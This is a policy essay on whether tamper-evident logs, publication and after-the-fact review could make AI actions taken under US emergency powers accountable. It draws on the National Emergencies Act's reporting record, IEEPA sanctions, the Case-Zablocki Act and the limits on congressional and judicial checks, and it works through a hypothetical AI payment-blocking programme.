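# Logging, disclosure and after-the-fact accountability for AI actions taken under emergency authority

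## Emergency authority, AI administration and the meaning of accountability

Emergency authority gives a government additional legal powers, or lifts legal limits on it, once someone entitled to do so declares an emergency or finds that one exists. Most countries provide for it. In her US Senate testimony, *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers*, Goitein (2024) of the Brennan Center for Justice counted at least 172 national constitutions with emergency provisions. Nobody can foresee a crisis in detail, so ordinary law may be inadequate when one arrives, and changing it may take too long. The government therefore gets extra power until the crisis passes or the legislature has time to act.

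Public bodies use AI systems, some of which now issue decisions and carry them out. When a government runs such a system under emergency powers, legislatures and courts may learn only much later what it did. One proposed remedy starts with a log that records the system's actions in order as they happen. The log would be tamper-evident, meaning that others could detect later changes or deletions, though the design would not prevent them. The government would have to publish the log, either immediately or after a delay. A court, legislature, inquiry or auditor would then conduct an after-the-fact review, examining the actions after they had taken effect.

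### What a declaration of emergency does

The US Constitution has no separate regime for emergencies. Congress writes most of the president's emergency powers in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) explains that many of them are unavailable until the president formally declares a national emergency. Goitein compares these powers to an advance medical directive because they are Congress's best guess at what a president might need when events move too fast for Congress to act.

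The National Emergencies Act (NEA) of 1976 governs how a president declares, renews, reports on and ends a national emergency. It came out of Senator Charles Mathias's discovery in the early 1970s that a declaration from 1950, at the start of the Korean War, was still in force and that the government was using it to fight in Vietnam. A Senate committee then found four outdated emergencies still in effect and listed some 470 legal provisions that gave the executive extraordinary powers.

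The list is shorter today, but a single emergency declaration still makes 137 statutory powers available, on subjects from military deployment to agriculture, according to *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025). Some of these powers let the president shut down or take over communications facilities, control domestic transport, or freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval.

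Declaring an emergency does not activate all of these powers at once. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the president must name the provision of law behind an emergency power before anyone may use it. For most US emergencies, that provision is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which presidents use mainly for sanctions. IEEPA also requires an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. Because the president has to name only the statute, the public learns that IEEPA is in use but nothing about the individual freezes that officials will order under it.

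On 29 January 2026, for example, President Trump declared a national emergency over the government of Cuba. On 1 May a second order, the White House's *Imposing Sanctions on Those Responsible for Repression in Cuba* (2026), invoked IEEPA and blocked all property within US jurisdiction of any foreign person whom the Secretary of State or the Secretary of the Treasury determines to meet any one of its criteria. These criteria include working in Cuba's energy, mining or financial sector and being an adult relative of someone already on the list. Owners may not transfer, withdraw or otherwise deal in their blocked property. Agency heads may delegate their authority under the order within their agencies.

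The National Emergencies Act does not define a national emergency. The Congressional Research Service lists four aspects of one: it is sudden, it is grave, someone has to perceive it as an emergency, and it calls for immediate action that existing rules may not cover. Under the Act, the president decides whether an emergency exists. Goitein argues from the legislative history that Congress never meant this discretion to be unlimited. One committee report did refer to "a grave national crisis", but the Act does not include those words.

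### Why checks before action weaken

In ordinary times, a government usually cannot take someone's property until a legislature has authorised the measure, a judge has approved it where required, and the person affected has had notice and a chance to object. Emergency authority loosens all of these checks. Congress gave its approval years earlier, without knowing the particular case, and an asset freeze needs no judge.

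The Cuba order dispenses with prior notice because people can move funds instantaneously, so warning them would make the measures "ineffectual". That reason is hard to dismiss, since a freeze announced even a day ahead would capture very little money. But without notice, a person listed by mistake learns of the freeze from the bank.

Leaders were acting first and seeking approval later long before electronic payments existed. In April 1861, with Congress out of session, Abraham Lincoln blockaded the ports of the seceding states. In May he enlarged the regular army by 22,714 men, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies. In July he told Congress he trusted it would "readily ratify" what he had done, and it did ratify the troop increases. The Congressional Research Service cites scholarly opinion that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court effectively restrained him.

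Real urgency can justify some weakening of checks, but an emergency declaration weakens them even when nothing is urgent. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had repeatedly refused to fund, and said, "I didn't need to do this." The declaration gave him the same statutory powers as one made after a surprise attack. Goitein, who campaigns for reform of emergency powers laws, counts nine more declarations in the first eight months of Trump's second term and regards none of them as a necessary response to a true emergency.

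### Three roles for an AI system

An AI system can be involved in using emergency powers in three ways. It can advise, for example by flagging accounts that look suspicious, while an official decides what to do. It can prepare a decision, such as an order to freeze an account, for an official to approve or reject. Or it can act alone, so that the freeze takes effect before any official has seen it. "AI action" means any step with legal or practical effect that an AI system decides or carries out for a public body, whether or not a human approves it. Advice alone is not an AI action, although advice that officials always follow is hard to distinguish from a decision.

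British law already distinguishes between AI systems that make decisions and those that advise officials (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). Since February 2026, a person subject to a significant decision based on personal data and solely on automated processing has had the right to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Those rights do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if the AI system heavily influenced the result. In such cases, officials still have an older common-law duty to inform themselves properly before deciding. Huq argues that this duty should extend to asking whether the AI system is suitable and reliable. However, the test is lenient, since a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made.

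Accountability therefore depends a good deal on whether humans are really involved, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. The management scholar Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that the human often appears only at the end of the chain, reviewing outputs already shaped by other people's choices of objectives and data. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which covers Australian government among other settings, points out that AI agents perform legally significant acts faster, and in greater numbers, than any accountable official can review one by one. It also warns that an output no authorised officer has adopted may not count as a decision in law. This problem might be discovered only after a freeze is already in force.

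AI is now common in American government, though the evidence concerns ordinary administration. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the Internal Revenue Service was bringing AI agents into its appeals and chief counsel's offices after losing a quarter of its staff. Emergencies may lead the government to use AI more. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* hypothesizes that AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts, in part because presidents will rely more on emergency powers.

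### A hypothetical case: 200,000 blocked payments

Suppose that a president declares a national emergency over a foreign network that is paying for attacks on power stations. An order under IEEPA blocks every payment to the network or on its behalf. The Treasury connects an AI system to the banks' payment traffic. The system compares each payment with intelligence reports and known account patterns, decides whether the order covers it, and if so blocks it without human approval. It blocks 200,000 payments in 30 days. The case and its numbers are hypothetical.

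That rate is about 6,700 blocks a day, or one every 13 seconds. By comparison, Canadian police action under a February 2022 emergency economic order had frozen about 280 financial products, worth some C$7.9 million, by the 21st of that month, according to a parliamentary record on openparliament.ca. The comparison is loose because freezing an account is different from blocking a payment, but a parliamentary committee could read 280 files and could not read 200,000.

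Adding a human approver would help less than one might hope. Twenty officials working eight-hour days, with no other duties, would have about one minute for each payment over the month. If the system were wrong once in a hundred times, it would stop 2,000 payments without cause, some of them presumably wages or rent. A minute is not long enough to identify those mistakes. Some uses don't allow even a minute, since cyber operations and autonomous weapons engagements finish in milliseconds, according to a LawAI post.

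Recording the blocks, on the other hand, is cheap. An AI system's inputs and outputs are already data and mostly just need to be kept, while a human official's reasons go on file only if somebody takes the time to write them down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build logs that capture an agent's inputs, its calls to other software, its outputs and their outcomes, and its reasoning traces, which are the text a model writes while working towards an answer. At ten kilobytes an entry, the whole month of blocks would fill two gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Entries with long reasoning traces would take more room, but not enough to make storage a serious expense.

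AI therefore makes an act harder to review beforehand but easier to record in detail. The case for relying on logs during emergencies rests largely on this trade-off. But a detailed record may still be hard to understand. Caputo treats "scrutability", the degree to which outsiders can understand government action and attribute it to someone, as a precondition of accountability rather than accountability itself.

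### What accountability requires

The word "accountability" began in bookkeeping. In 1085 William I made the property holders of England render a count of what they held, whereas today it is mostly rulers who must give an account. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, court or audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

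A log supplies material only for the first part, giving an account. In the payment case, an entry might show that the system blocked a transfer of $1,840 at 3.12 on the ninth night, along with the data it used. The entry would not include the Treasury's reasons for setting the system to block transfers so readily. People at the Treasury would have to explain and justify that choice to a body entitled to hear their account.

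Publication lets more people read the material, but Bovens insists that transparency is not accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. The Treasury could post all 200,000 entries on a website and never answer a question about one of them. Review adds questioning and judgement, but consequences may have to come from another body. Ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose mismanagement but cannot enforce a remedy, so they depend on a parliament to put pressure on the minister.

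Scholars disagree about whether accountability must include consequences for the actor. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, so a government that logged and published its actions and sat through a review would have been accountable, whatever happened next. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, since without it the actor is only volunteering information. His stricter version seems better for emergency powers, because a government that has already acted and got what it wanted loses little by answering questions afterwards.

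Accountability also needs an actor, and an AI system is poorly suited to that role because nobody can dismiss it or make it pay damages. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a policy that outsiders cannot tell who did what. In the payment case, the president signed the order, the Secretary of the Treasury delegated the work, a technical team chose the settings, a company may have supplied the model, and the banks carried out the blocks. A forum can hold responsible the whole agency, its head, every member equally, or each person in proportion to what they did. Bovens considers this last approach the most morally adequate. It also needs the most evidence, so a log of who authorised the system and who changed its settings would help most with this approach.

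All of this happens after the fact, which is a weakness for someone whose rent payment did not go through. Bovens allows that officials who expect a hostile judgement later may change what they do now. This works only to the extent that they believe the record will survive and somebody with power over them will read it.

### The state of the proposal

The full combination of logging, publication and review is still a proposal. Searches of research papers, news and the wider web in December 2026 found no government that uses all three together for AI actions under emergency powers, though the searches were not exhaustive and did not cover laws that might partly resemble this combination. The Singapore guidance covers logging and tamper-evidence but does not bind any government. For administrative law in general, Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system's purpose, testing,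 monitoring and versions, and that courts defer to agencies that audit their systems properly.

Some critics would focus instead on controls that apply before AI is used. Santoro argues that audits and reporting requirements come too late in the decision cycle, and that governments should set limits before deployment on what a system may optimise, what data it may use and when it must stop for a human. A LawAI commentary proposes that Congress designate high-risk areas in which the president could use AI only after submitting a detailed plan and winning approval. Congress could grant these approvals before a crisis, so the lack of time during one is not a decisive objection.

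Experience with the standby powers is a stronger one. Congress also approved those powers in advance, and it wrote them broadly because it could not know what a future crisis would need. A plan for an AI payment-blocking system would face the same difficulty. It could cap the number of blocks or require a human to approve those above a certain sum, and in the hypothetical case either limit might have spared many people. Congress would still need a record of the 200,000 blocks to find out whether the Treasury had followed the plan.

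## What the National Emergencies Act requires presidents to report, and what they filed

Since 1976, the National Emergencies Act has required presidents to keep their emergency orders and rules on file, send them to Congress, and report emergency spending. Subsections (a), (b) and (c) of section 1641 in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title set out these duties in that order. Presidents do send Congress their orders, but they have been less consistent about reporting spending, and some of the most expensive emergencies have no spending report on record.

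### Orders and rules

A president who declares a national emergency must maintain a file and index of all "significant orders", including executive orders and proclamations. Each executive agency must do the same for the rules and regulations it issues under the declaration. All of these must go to Congress "promptly", by confidential means where appropriate. The Act does not define "significant" or specify a number of days for "promptly".

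Goitein recounts that before 1976, presidents did not have to identify the powers they were using or keep Congress informed. Under the Act, Congress began receiving the orders and rules, but not a list of what officials did under them. In the hypothetical payment case, the president's file would hold the order against the foreign network, and the Treasury's file would hold any regulations that carried it out. Neither file would have to include the 200,000 blocks, because stopping one transfer is not a rule and is hardly a significant presidential order.

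Recent examples of orders reaching Congress are easy to find. A letter of 7 August 2025 from the White House (2025) to the Speaker of the House cites the Act and gives notice of an order changing tariff rates. President Trump ended an emergency dating from 2004 on 30 June 2025, and his report on that order was in the Congressional Record's *Executive and Other Communications* (2025) by 9 July. Presidents have a reason to report these orders promptly, because they also use them to name the statutes whose powers they want to use.

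### Spending reports and IEEPA reports

Subsection (c) gives the president 90 days after each six-month period to report total government spending "directly attributable" to the powers the declaration conferred. A final report is due within 90 days after the emergency ends. The Act requires a total but not a breakdown, so a letter with a single figure would seem to be enough.

In the payment case, the first of these reports would be due about nine months after the declaration, or eight months after the AI system blocked its last payment. It might include the cost of computers and staff, but the president would not have to report how many payments the system blocked or whose they were.

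IEEPA, the sanctions statute behind most US emergencies, has separate reporting rules in section 1703. A president who uses it must immediately explain to Congress what the circumstances are, why they amount to an unusual and extraordinary threat, what actions will follow and why those actions are necessary. At least every six months after that, the president must report the actions taken since the last report. These reports come closer to what a reviewer of AI actions would want, because they cover what the government did as well as what it spent.

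The opening report can consist largely of the president's own opinion. In an April 2025 message printed in the Congressional Record (2025), President Trump described large and persistent trade deficits as the threat behind his tariff emergency and attributed them to other countries' economic policies. He wrote that action was necessary "in my judgement". The message did give Congress reasons, which section 1641 does not require.

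### The filings on record

These reports are hard to trace. An agency may deliver a paper copy to Congress, where clerks record it as an "executive communication", print a short abstract in the Congressional Record and pass the document to a committee. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act Expenditure Reports* (August 2023) describes a search of the database of those abstracts. The search found evidence of spending reports for emergencies that invoked IEEPA, but did not identify any for emergencies that relied only on other powers.

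They also warned that this did not prove the reports were never sent, because an agency could have given one directly to a committee without the clerks recording it. Goitein went a little further in her May 2024 Senate testimony, saying that the executive branch appeared to have stopped submitting spending reports more than twenty years earlier, except for emergencies resting solely on IEEPA. Her statement is second-hand, since she relied on a 2017 *USA Today* article, but the database search, within its limits, agrees with it.

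The IEEPA filings have continued. On 15 July 2025, the House section of the Congressional Record (2025) listed four six-month reports from the Treasury on the emergencies over Lebanon, Mali, hostage-taking and transnational criminal organisations. Each entry cites both section 1641(c) and section 1703(c), so one document evidently meets both reporting requirements. The Senate's list of 9 July also includes a report on Hong Kong, and the House's list of 8 August, also in the Congressional Record (2025), includes one on foreign interference in elections.

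These entries don't give the period each report covers, so we can't tell from them whether the Treasury filed on time. President Biden declared the hostage-taking emergency on 19 July 2022, so its six-month periods end every January and July. The report Congress received in July 2025 was more than two months late if it covered the period ending that January, but it may have been on time if the Treasury counts its periods from another date. The five emergencies in the July lists all began between 14 July and 1 August of their respective years, which suggests that the Treasury files on a regular schedule.

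Only a small minority of the emergencies have no recorded spending reports. Goitein counted 79 emergencies under the Act by May 2024, of which presidents declared 72 solely or mainly to impose economic sanctions. Sanctions cost the government little beyond the salaries of the people who run them, and Congress has spending reports for these emergencies. It apparently has none for the emergencies among the other seven that involved a great deal of spending, including those that presidents used to enlarge the armed forces after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to move military construction money to the border wall in 2019, and to respond to COVID-19.

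According to the Congressional Research Service, presidents authorise the Treasury Secretary to submit the spending reports when they declare an emergency under IEEPA, but their other declarations do not assign that job to anyone, so it stays with the president.

### The COVID-19 reports

President Trump declared the COVID-19 pandemic a national emergency on 13 March 2020. The declaration let the government loosen healthcare rules, call reservists to active duty and give importers more time to meet their obligations. The emergency lasted until 10 April 2023, when President Biden signed a law ending it. It spanned six full six-month periods, so the two presidents owed Congress six periodic reports and a final one. The first was due in December 2020, while Trump was still in office, though Republican critics later directed their complaints at Biden.

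In June 2023 an opinion article in The Washington Times (2023) complained that the Biden administration had not produced any report despite repeated requests from both chambers of Congress. On 7 July, two days before the final report was due, Biden signed a memorandum (Federal Register, 2023) that authorised the Secretary of Health and Human Services to submit the COVID-19 reports in consultation with the Treasury. It also authorised the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on two other emergencies outside the usual Treasury arrangement, one concerning Cuba that dated from 1996 and one concerning Russian-affiliated ships.

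The memorandum "authorized" the secretaries to submit information but did not order them to, and it set no date. It also stated that it created no right enforceable against the government. It did assign the task to particular departments, so the reports should have followed if the only problem had been that no one was assigned to write them.

The Cato Institute's *Enhancing Transparency over Emergency Spending Reporting* (October 2023) concluded that Biden had apparently not filed. In June 2024, Representative Paul Gosar of Arizona, who had sponsored the law ending the emergency, offered an amendment to a spending bill. His *Amendment to H.R. 8773, as Reported* (2024) would have barred bonuses, raises and promotions for all Treasury employees until the Treasury Secretary produced a COVID-19 report. Biden had assigned the reporting to Health and Human Services, so the amendment would have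 punished the staff of a department that was only supposed to be consulted.

The final report had still not arrived by April 2025, according to *Time for Congress to Claw Back Unspent COVID-19 Emergency Funds*, an opinion article by the same congressman in The Gateway Pundit. Searches in December 2026 found no filing by Health and Human Services either. Much of this evidence comes from Biden's political opponents, but the administration could have refuted them by producing the report, and there is no sign that it did.

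### Emergencies declared since 2025

On 20 January 2025 President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border that, in the proclamation's words, "requires use of the Armed Forces". The Congressional Research Service's *Diverting Military Construction Funds During a National Emergency* discusses the emergency in connection with a power to build military projects that Congress has not otherwise authorised. Trump extended the emergency for another year in January 2026, according to AILA's *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies* (2026). The first spending report was due by 18 October 2025, and two more were due by December 2026.

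Searches that month found none of the three, but did find the White House's *Notice on Declaring a National Emergency at the Southern Border*. This communication to Congress about authority over Coast Guard members cites subsection (b). So Congress has at least one of the orders for this emergency, but may have none of the spending totals.

The tariff emergency of 2 April 2025 may be an exception to the better record under IEEPA. Two six-month reports on it were due by July 2026, and the same searches found neither. This is weak evidence, because a filing can easily go unnoticed, and it does not show that the administration has stopped reporting on new emergencies.

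### Why reports go missing

Subsection (c) relies on presidents to report their own use of power. Self-reporting is common, and it can work when the person reporting loses something by staying silent. The Act's renewal provision, unlike subsection (c), creates that incentive. An emergency ends automatically on its anniversary unless, in the preceding 90 days, the president publishes a renewal notice and sends it to Congress. Trump signed the 2026 notice for the border emergency eight days before the deadline. He signed the one for the tariff emergency, published in the Federal Register as *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Trade Practices* (2026), nine days before. An emergency declared in 1979 is still in force because every president since has renewed it.

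Comparing renewal notices with spending reports is not entirely fair, because a notice is a short text while a report may require figures from several departments. But a president who forgets the notice loses the emergency powers, while the Act attaches no penalty to a missing report. Members of Congress can complain, or can try to end the emergency by a joint resolution, which the president may veto.

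Some reports may be missing because officials believe they have nothing to report. The Cato Institute puts spending during the COVID-19 emergency at more than $7 trillion, and Gosar puts it at $6.4 trillion. Most of that money came from relief laws Congress passed during the pandemic, not from powers the declaration made available. If "directly attributable" is read narrowly, a report might cover little more than reservists' pay. The declaration also supported a pause in student loan payments, and the Act does not make clear whether the interest the government gave up counts as an expenditure. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress define "directly attributable" or have the White House budget office do so. Congress could also require presidents to explain any decision that there was no attributable spending.

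Even a report that reaches Congress may be hard to find afterwards. The clerks keep no copies, so the full text usually exists only in a committee's internal records. The Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act, passed in 2022, requires the Government Publishing Office to put reports from federal agencies on a public website, but it does not cover the president, the vice president or the Executive Office of the President. Spending reports under the National Emergencies Act are formally the president's, so the 2022 law does not guarantee that they will be posted there. The few reports that the Treasury has published lack detail, according to the Cato Institute.

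In July 2023 Gosar and Senator Roger Marshall introduced a bill to make emergency spending subject to the same public reporting rules as other federal money. It never left committee and died on 3 January 2025, according to BillTrack50's *National Emergency Expenditure Reporting Transparency Act* (2023). The House Budget Committee Democrats' *Congressional Power of the Purse Act* (2025) would require the president to report on emergency spending in the annual budget. In *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, recommends publishing the spending reports and adding a six-monthly report on what the president has done. The six-monthly report matters most for AI systems, because a spending total would not show how many payments were blocked.

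### The Case-Zablocki Act

Congress has tried harder to fix another reporting law, the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, and the results suggest the limits of stricter rules. Congress passed the act after learning that the executive branch had made military base and assistance agreements without telling it. The act originally required the State Department to send Congress every international agreement other than a treaty within 60 days of its taking effect. The department was often late, and in 1978 Congress began to require an annual explanation of every late report. Congress later cut off money for unreported agreements twice, but, as the Cato Institute points out, funding resumed as soon as the department sent the text. An agency could therefore ignore the deadline until it needed the money.

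In *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, law professors Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2020) describe suing for the memos sent to Congress with executive agreements and obtaining 5,689 of them, covering 1989 to 2017. They compared the memos with a commercial database of agreements and interviewed officials. The reports were often late and probably incomplete, and almost a fifth of the memos cited legal authorities that the professors thought offered no plausible support. They blamed disorganisation, too few resources and outdated regulations, and found no plot to deceive Congress.

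Since a reform took effect in September 2023, the State Department has had to report international agreements monthly, listing each one after it is concluded and again after it takes effect. Other agencies must give the department their agreements within 15 days. The reporting requirement also covers important non-binding agreements, and the department must publish most texts, with their legal basis, within 120 days. *Transparency of International Agreements Under the Revised Case-Zablocki Act*, an assessment of the reform's first six months by the same three professors in Just Security, found it a major improvement, since the government had previously published only about half of its binding agreements and few of the non-binding ones. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies remain exempt from reporting non-binding agreements, although Defense probably makes more of them than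 the rest of the government combined.

The department had more trouble reporting on time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, examined the 311 agreements and non-binding instruments that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. According to GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), the department reported 90 of them late at one or both stages, by an average of 2.3 monthly cycles. Congress did not learn of one agreement from early November 2024 until the end of the following March. Fourteen of the late reports came in the first six months and 76 in the next twelve, so unfamiliarity with the new rules does not explain the delays. The department also missed the publication deadline about half the time.

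The reasons officials gave GAO were mostly ordinary: signed copies that were slow to arrive by post, translations, staff turnover and clerical mistakes. The State Department did not routinely record which agency had concluded an agreement or when that agency had handed it over, so staff had to search their emails to find out. Its monthly request told agencies to reply only if they had a non-binding instrument to report, so a missing reply could mean that an agency had nothing to report or that someone had forgotten. GAO's figures also cover only what the department eventually reported, so the 311 agreements exclude any that it never reported.

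Even so, the State Department was on time in more than two-thirds of cases, far better than the apparent record on COVID-19 spending. Congress can also measure the delay, because the agreements and the reports are both dated and because it ordered GAO to check compliance every three years for nine years. Section 1641 does not provide for an audit, which is partly why much less is known about whether emergency reports are late than about whether they exist.

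### What automatic logging would change

Automatic logging would remove most of the clerical causes of failure. An AI system that blocks payments can record the time of each block as it happens, without waiting for a signed copy or for someone to answer a monthly email. If each entry also included the legal power used and its cost, software could total the spending under each power in seconds. Congress would still have to decide which costs count as "directly attributable", but officials could no longer claim that the figures were too difficult to assemble.

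Logging could also make reporting the default. At present, Congress gets nothing if no one in the White House or a department writes the report. If the Treasury's system sent its log to a congressional office every night, the reports would continue until someone decided to switch them off. That decision might leave a record, and the person who made it might have to answer for it later. This would be a considerable gain, because the reporting duty seems to have lapsed largely through neglect.

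The department would still choose what the system records, and it could fill a required field with boilerplate. GAO found that the State Department used one blanket paragraph as the legal authority for its non-binding instruments, although its regulations call for a detailed description of the authority behind each. An AI system could attach an equally uninformative sentence to all 200,000 blocks. The log would be complete and on time, but a reader would not know why the Treasury believed the order covered a particular payment.

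Logging would not fix the law either. A log on a Treasury server is not a report to Congress unless a statute makes it one, and the 2022 publication law would still not cover the president. Logging also would not penalize a failure to report. Congress could do that by copying the rule on renewals, so that the authority to use an AI system under an emergency lapsed whenever its log stopped arriving. The Cato Institute suggests something similar for international agreements, in which funds for any agreement the executive reports late would be automatically restricted until Congress voted to lift the restriction. In a real crisis such a rule would be dangerous, because a broken data link could shut down a system that people depended on, so Congress would probably have to allow a few days for repairs.

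## Why legislatures and courts rarely check emergency action while it is under way

The missing spending reports would matter less if Congress itself examined each emergency every six months, as the National Emergencies Act requires. It has almost never done so, and since 1983 it has been unable to end an emergency by its own vote alone. Courts can also intervene, as the Supreme Court did in February 2026 when it ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs, but by then importers had been paying them for more than a year.

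### The six-monthly review

Section 202 of the Act requires each chamber of Congress to meet within six months of a declaration, and at least once every six months after that, to "consider a vote" on ending the emergency. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that the bill would force members to confront emergencies periodically and take the blame as well as the glory.

The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes how the Senate Foreign Relations Committee met in two consecutive review periods in 1980 to discuss the emergency over Iran. Both times, the committee's leaders, including its chairman, Frank Church, who had helped lead the investigation that produced the Act, wrote to President Carter that a resolution to end the emergency was not warranted. The Service found no public record of another such meeting until 2005. Goitein calculates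 that Congress should have met more than 90 times by May 2024.

The Act sets no penalty if the chambers fail to meet, and "consider a vote" does not clearly require a vote. Congress has come to treat the clause as an opportunity to vote. If a member introduces a resolution to end an emergency, the chambers may vote on it once in each six-month period. If no member introduces one, the period passes without a vote.

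### How Congress lost its veto

The 1976 text let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. The Supreme Court ruled out that method in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In that case, the House of Representatives had voted on its own to overturn the government's suspension of deportation for Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The Court held that Congress can change someone's legal position only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president.

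The same reasoning applied to concurrent resolutions, so in 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. An emergency that Congress could previously have ended over the president's objection now continues unless two-thirds of each chamber override the veto, so 34 of the 100 senators are enough to keep it going. This makes it hard to accept the argument of Senator Mathias, who had prompted the original Act and sponsored the amendment, that the change made little practical difference because a Congress and a president who disagreed would reach the same impasse either way.

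Under the Act's fast track, a committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution, and the full chamber should vote within three more. The second chamber then follows the same timetable, so Congress could take 36 days before any negotiation between the chambers or any veto. The hypothetical payment-blocking programme would have finished six days earlier.

Even this timetable is optional, because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules. In June 2021 the Democratic majority in the House switched off the fast track for a resolution by Representative Gosar to end the COVID-19 emergency. After he introduced an identical one two days later, the House switched off the fast track for every resolution on that emergency. Republicans used a similar method in March 2025 to protect the tariffs on Canada, declaring that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days.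 They later blocked votes on the worldwide tariffs until 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Senate rejects resolution to stop tariffs in tie vote* (2025).

### What happened when Congress voted

Neither chamber of Congress voted on ending an emergency until 2019. The table lists the main votes since then. Those up to 2023 come from the Congressional Research Service. Sources for the later votes include the Congressional Record for the Senate's first resolution on Canada, Bloomberg Government's *Democrats Fail to End Trump's Energy Emergency as Costs Spike* (2025) for the energy votes, and Fortune (2026) for the House vote of February 2026.

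| Date | Emergency | House | Senate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2019 | Southern border | 245–182 | 59–41 | Vetoed; House override failed, 248–181 |
| September 2019 | Southern border | 236–174 | 54–41 | Vetoed; Senate override failed, 53–36 |
| March 2022 | COVID-19 | No vote | 48–47 | No House action |
| November 2022 | COVID-19 | No vote | 62–36 | No House action |
| February–March 2023 | COVID-19 | 229–197 | 68–23 | President Biden signed it |
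| July 2023 | Five sanctions emergencies | 26 to 30 in favour of each | No vote | House rejected all five |
| April 2025 | Canada tariffs | No vote | 51–48 | No House action |
| April 2025 | Worldwide tariffs | No vote | 49–49 | Failed |
| February and October 2025 | Energy | No vote | 47–51 in October | Senate rejected both |
| October 2025 | Brazil, Canada and worldwide tariffs | No vote | Passed three resolutions | No House action |
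| February 2026 | Canada tariffs | 219–211 | No vote found | Sent to a Senate committee |

Congress has ended only one emergency this way, and the president did not resist. Biden had already promised to end the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023, so the resolution he signed that April shortened it by about a month. If he had vetoed it, the 229 House votes for it would have fallen short of the 284 needed to override him.

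The House vote on Canada in February 2026 had even less chance of taking effect. Six Republicans joined the Democrats, but The Washington Times (2026) reported that a veto was certain and a two-thirds majority out of reach. The resolution went to the Senate Finance Committee the next day, and FastDemocracy's bill tracking page, *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025*, showed no further action as of March. Limited searches in December 2026 found no later votes under the Act.

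Some emergencies continue because Congress approves of them. The five that the House voted on in July 2023 supported sanctions connected with Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria, and some were well over a decade old. None of the resolutions to end them won more than 30 votes, so these are not cases in which Congress wanted to stop the president and could not.

The threat of a vote may also have led a president to end an emergency once. In October 2005 Representative George Miller introduced a resolution to end the emergency that President Bush had declared after Hurricane Katrina to suspend minimum wage rules for reconstruction work. Bush revoked the declaration 14 days later, one day before the committee's deadline. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that he wanted to avoid a vote.

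### How courts are slowed

Judges are reluctant to ask whether an emergency exists. Diamond (2026) writes in *One Emergency After Another* that they often treat direct challenges to a declaration as "political questions" that courts should not decide. The declaration is the only meaningful condition on nearly 100 of the statutory powers it makes available, so courts that will not examine it arguably have nothing else to examine. One such power lets the president waive limits on directing investment in domestic industry once a national emergency is declared.

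A court also needs a plaintiff with standing, meaning someone who has suffered a concrete injury that the court could remedy. In December 2020, almost 22 months after the 2019 border wall emergency was declared, a federal appeals court rejected El Paso County's challenge to it because the county had not shown such an injury. In the payment case, a tenant whose rent did not arrive would have standing, but would first have to find out that the Treasury had blocked the payment.

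The tenant might also have to dispute a match with an intelligence report without seeing the report, because IEEPA allows the government to show classified evidence to the judge but not to the other side.

The government also benefits from limits on discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains documents and testimony from the other. Courts reviewing agency decisions usually work from a record that the agency compiles. Diamond, who works for an environmental law organisation, argues that judges should demand more evidence from an administration that repeatedly declares doubtful emergencies. A log made while an AI system acted would make it harder for an agency to supply a better reason afterwards.

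Finally, a case can become moot, meaning the dispute ends before the court decides it. From March 2020 the government used a public health order known as Title 42 to expel migrants without the usual asylum process. The Supreme Court agreed in December 2022 to hear a dispute about the order, but disposed of the case as moot in May 2023 because the order had expired. A request to stop a 30-day payment-blocking programme would probably be moot before the first full hearing, though a claim for money might survive.

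Courts can still stop emergency action. Diamond cites a Trump-appointed judge who blocked the use of National Guard troops in Oregon after finding the president's reasons "simply untethered to facts". Five courts stopped the Trump administration from halting offshore wind construction, despite its national security claims. Biden relied on the COVID-19 emergency for his plan to cancel more than $400 billion in student debt, and courts blocked it before the government had cancelled any loans. They had time because people had to apply and officials had to process the applications. An AI system that blocks payments as they arrive gives courts no time to step in before it acts.

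### The tariff ruling of February 2026

On 1 February 2025 President Trump ordered a 25% tariff on most Canadian goods, citing a national emergency over illegal drugs (Bloomberg Government, *BGOV Bill Analysis*, 2026). He ordered tariffs on Mexico and China the same day, and tariffs on nearly every country followed in April. On 20 February 2026, 384 days after the first order, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) did not authorise any of them.

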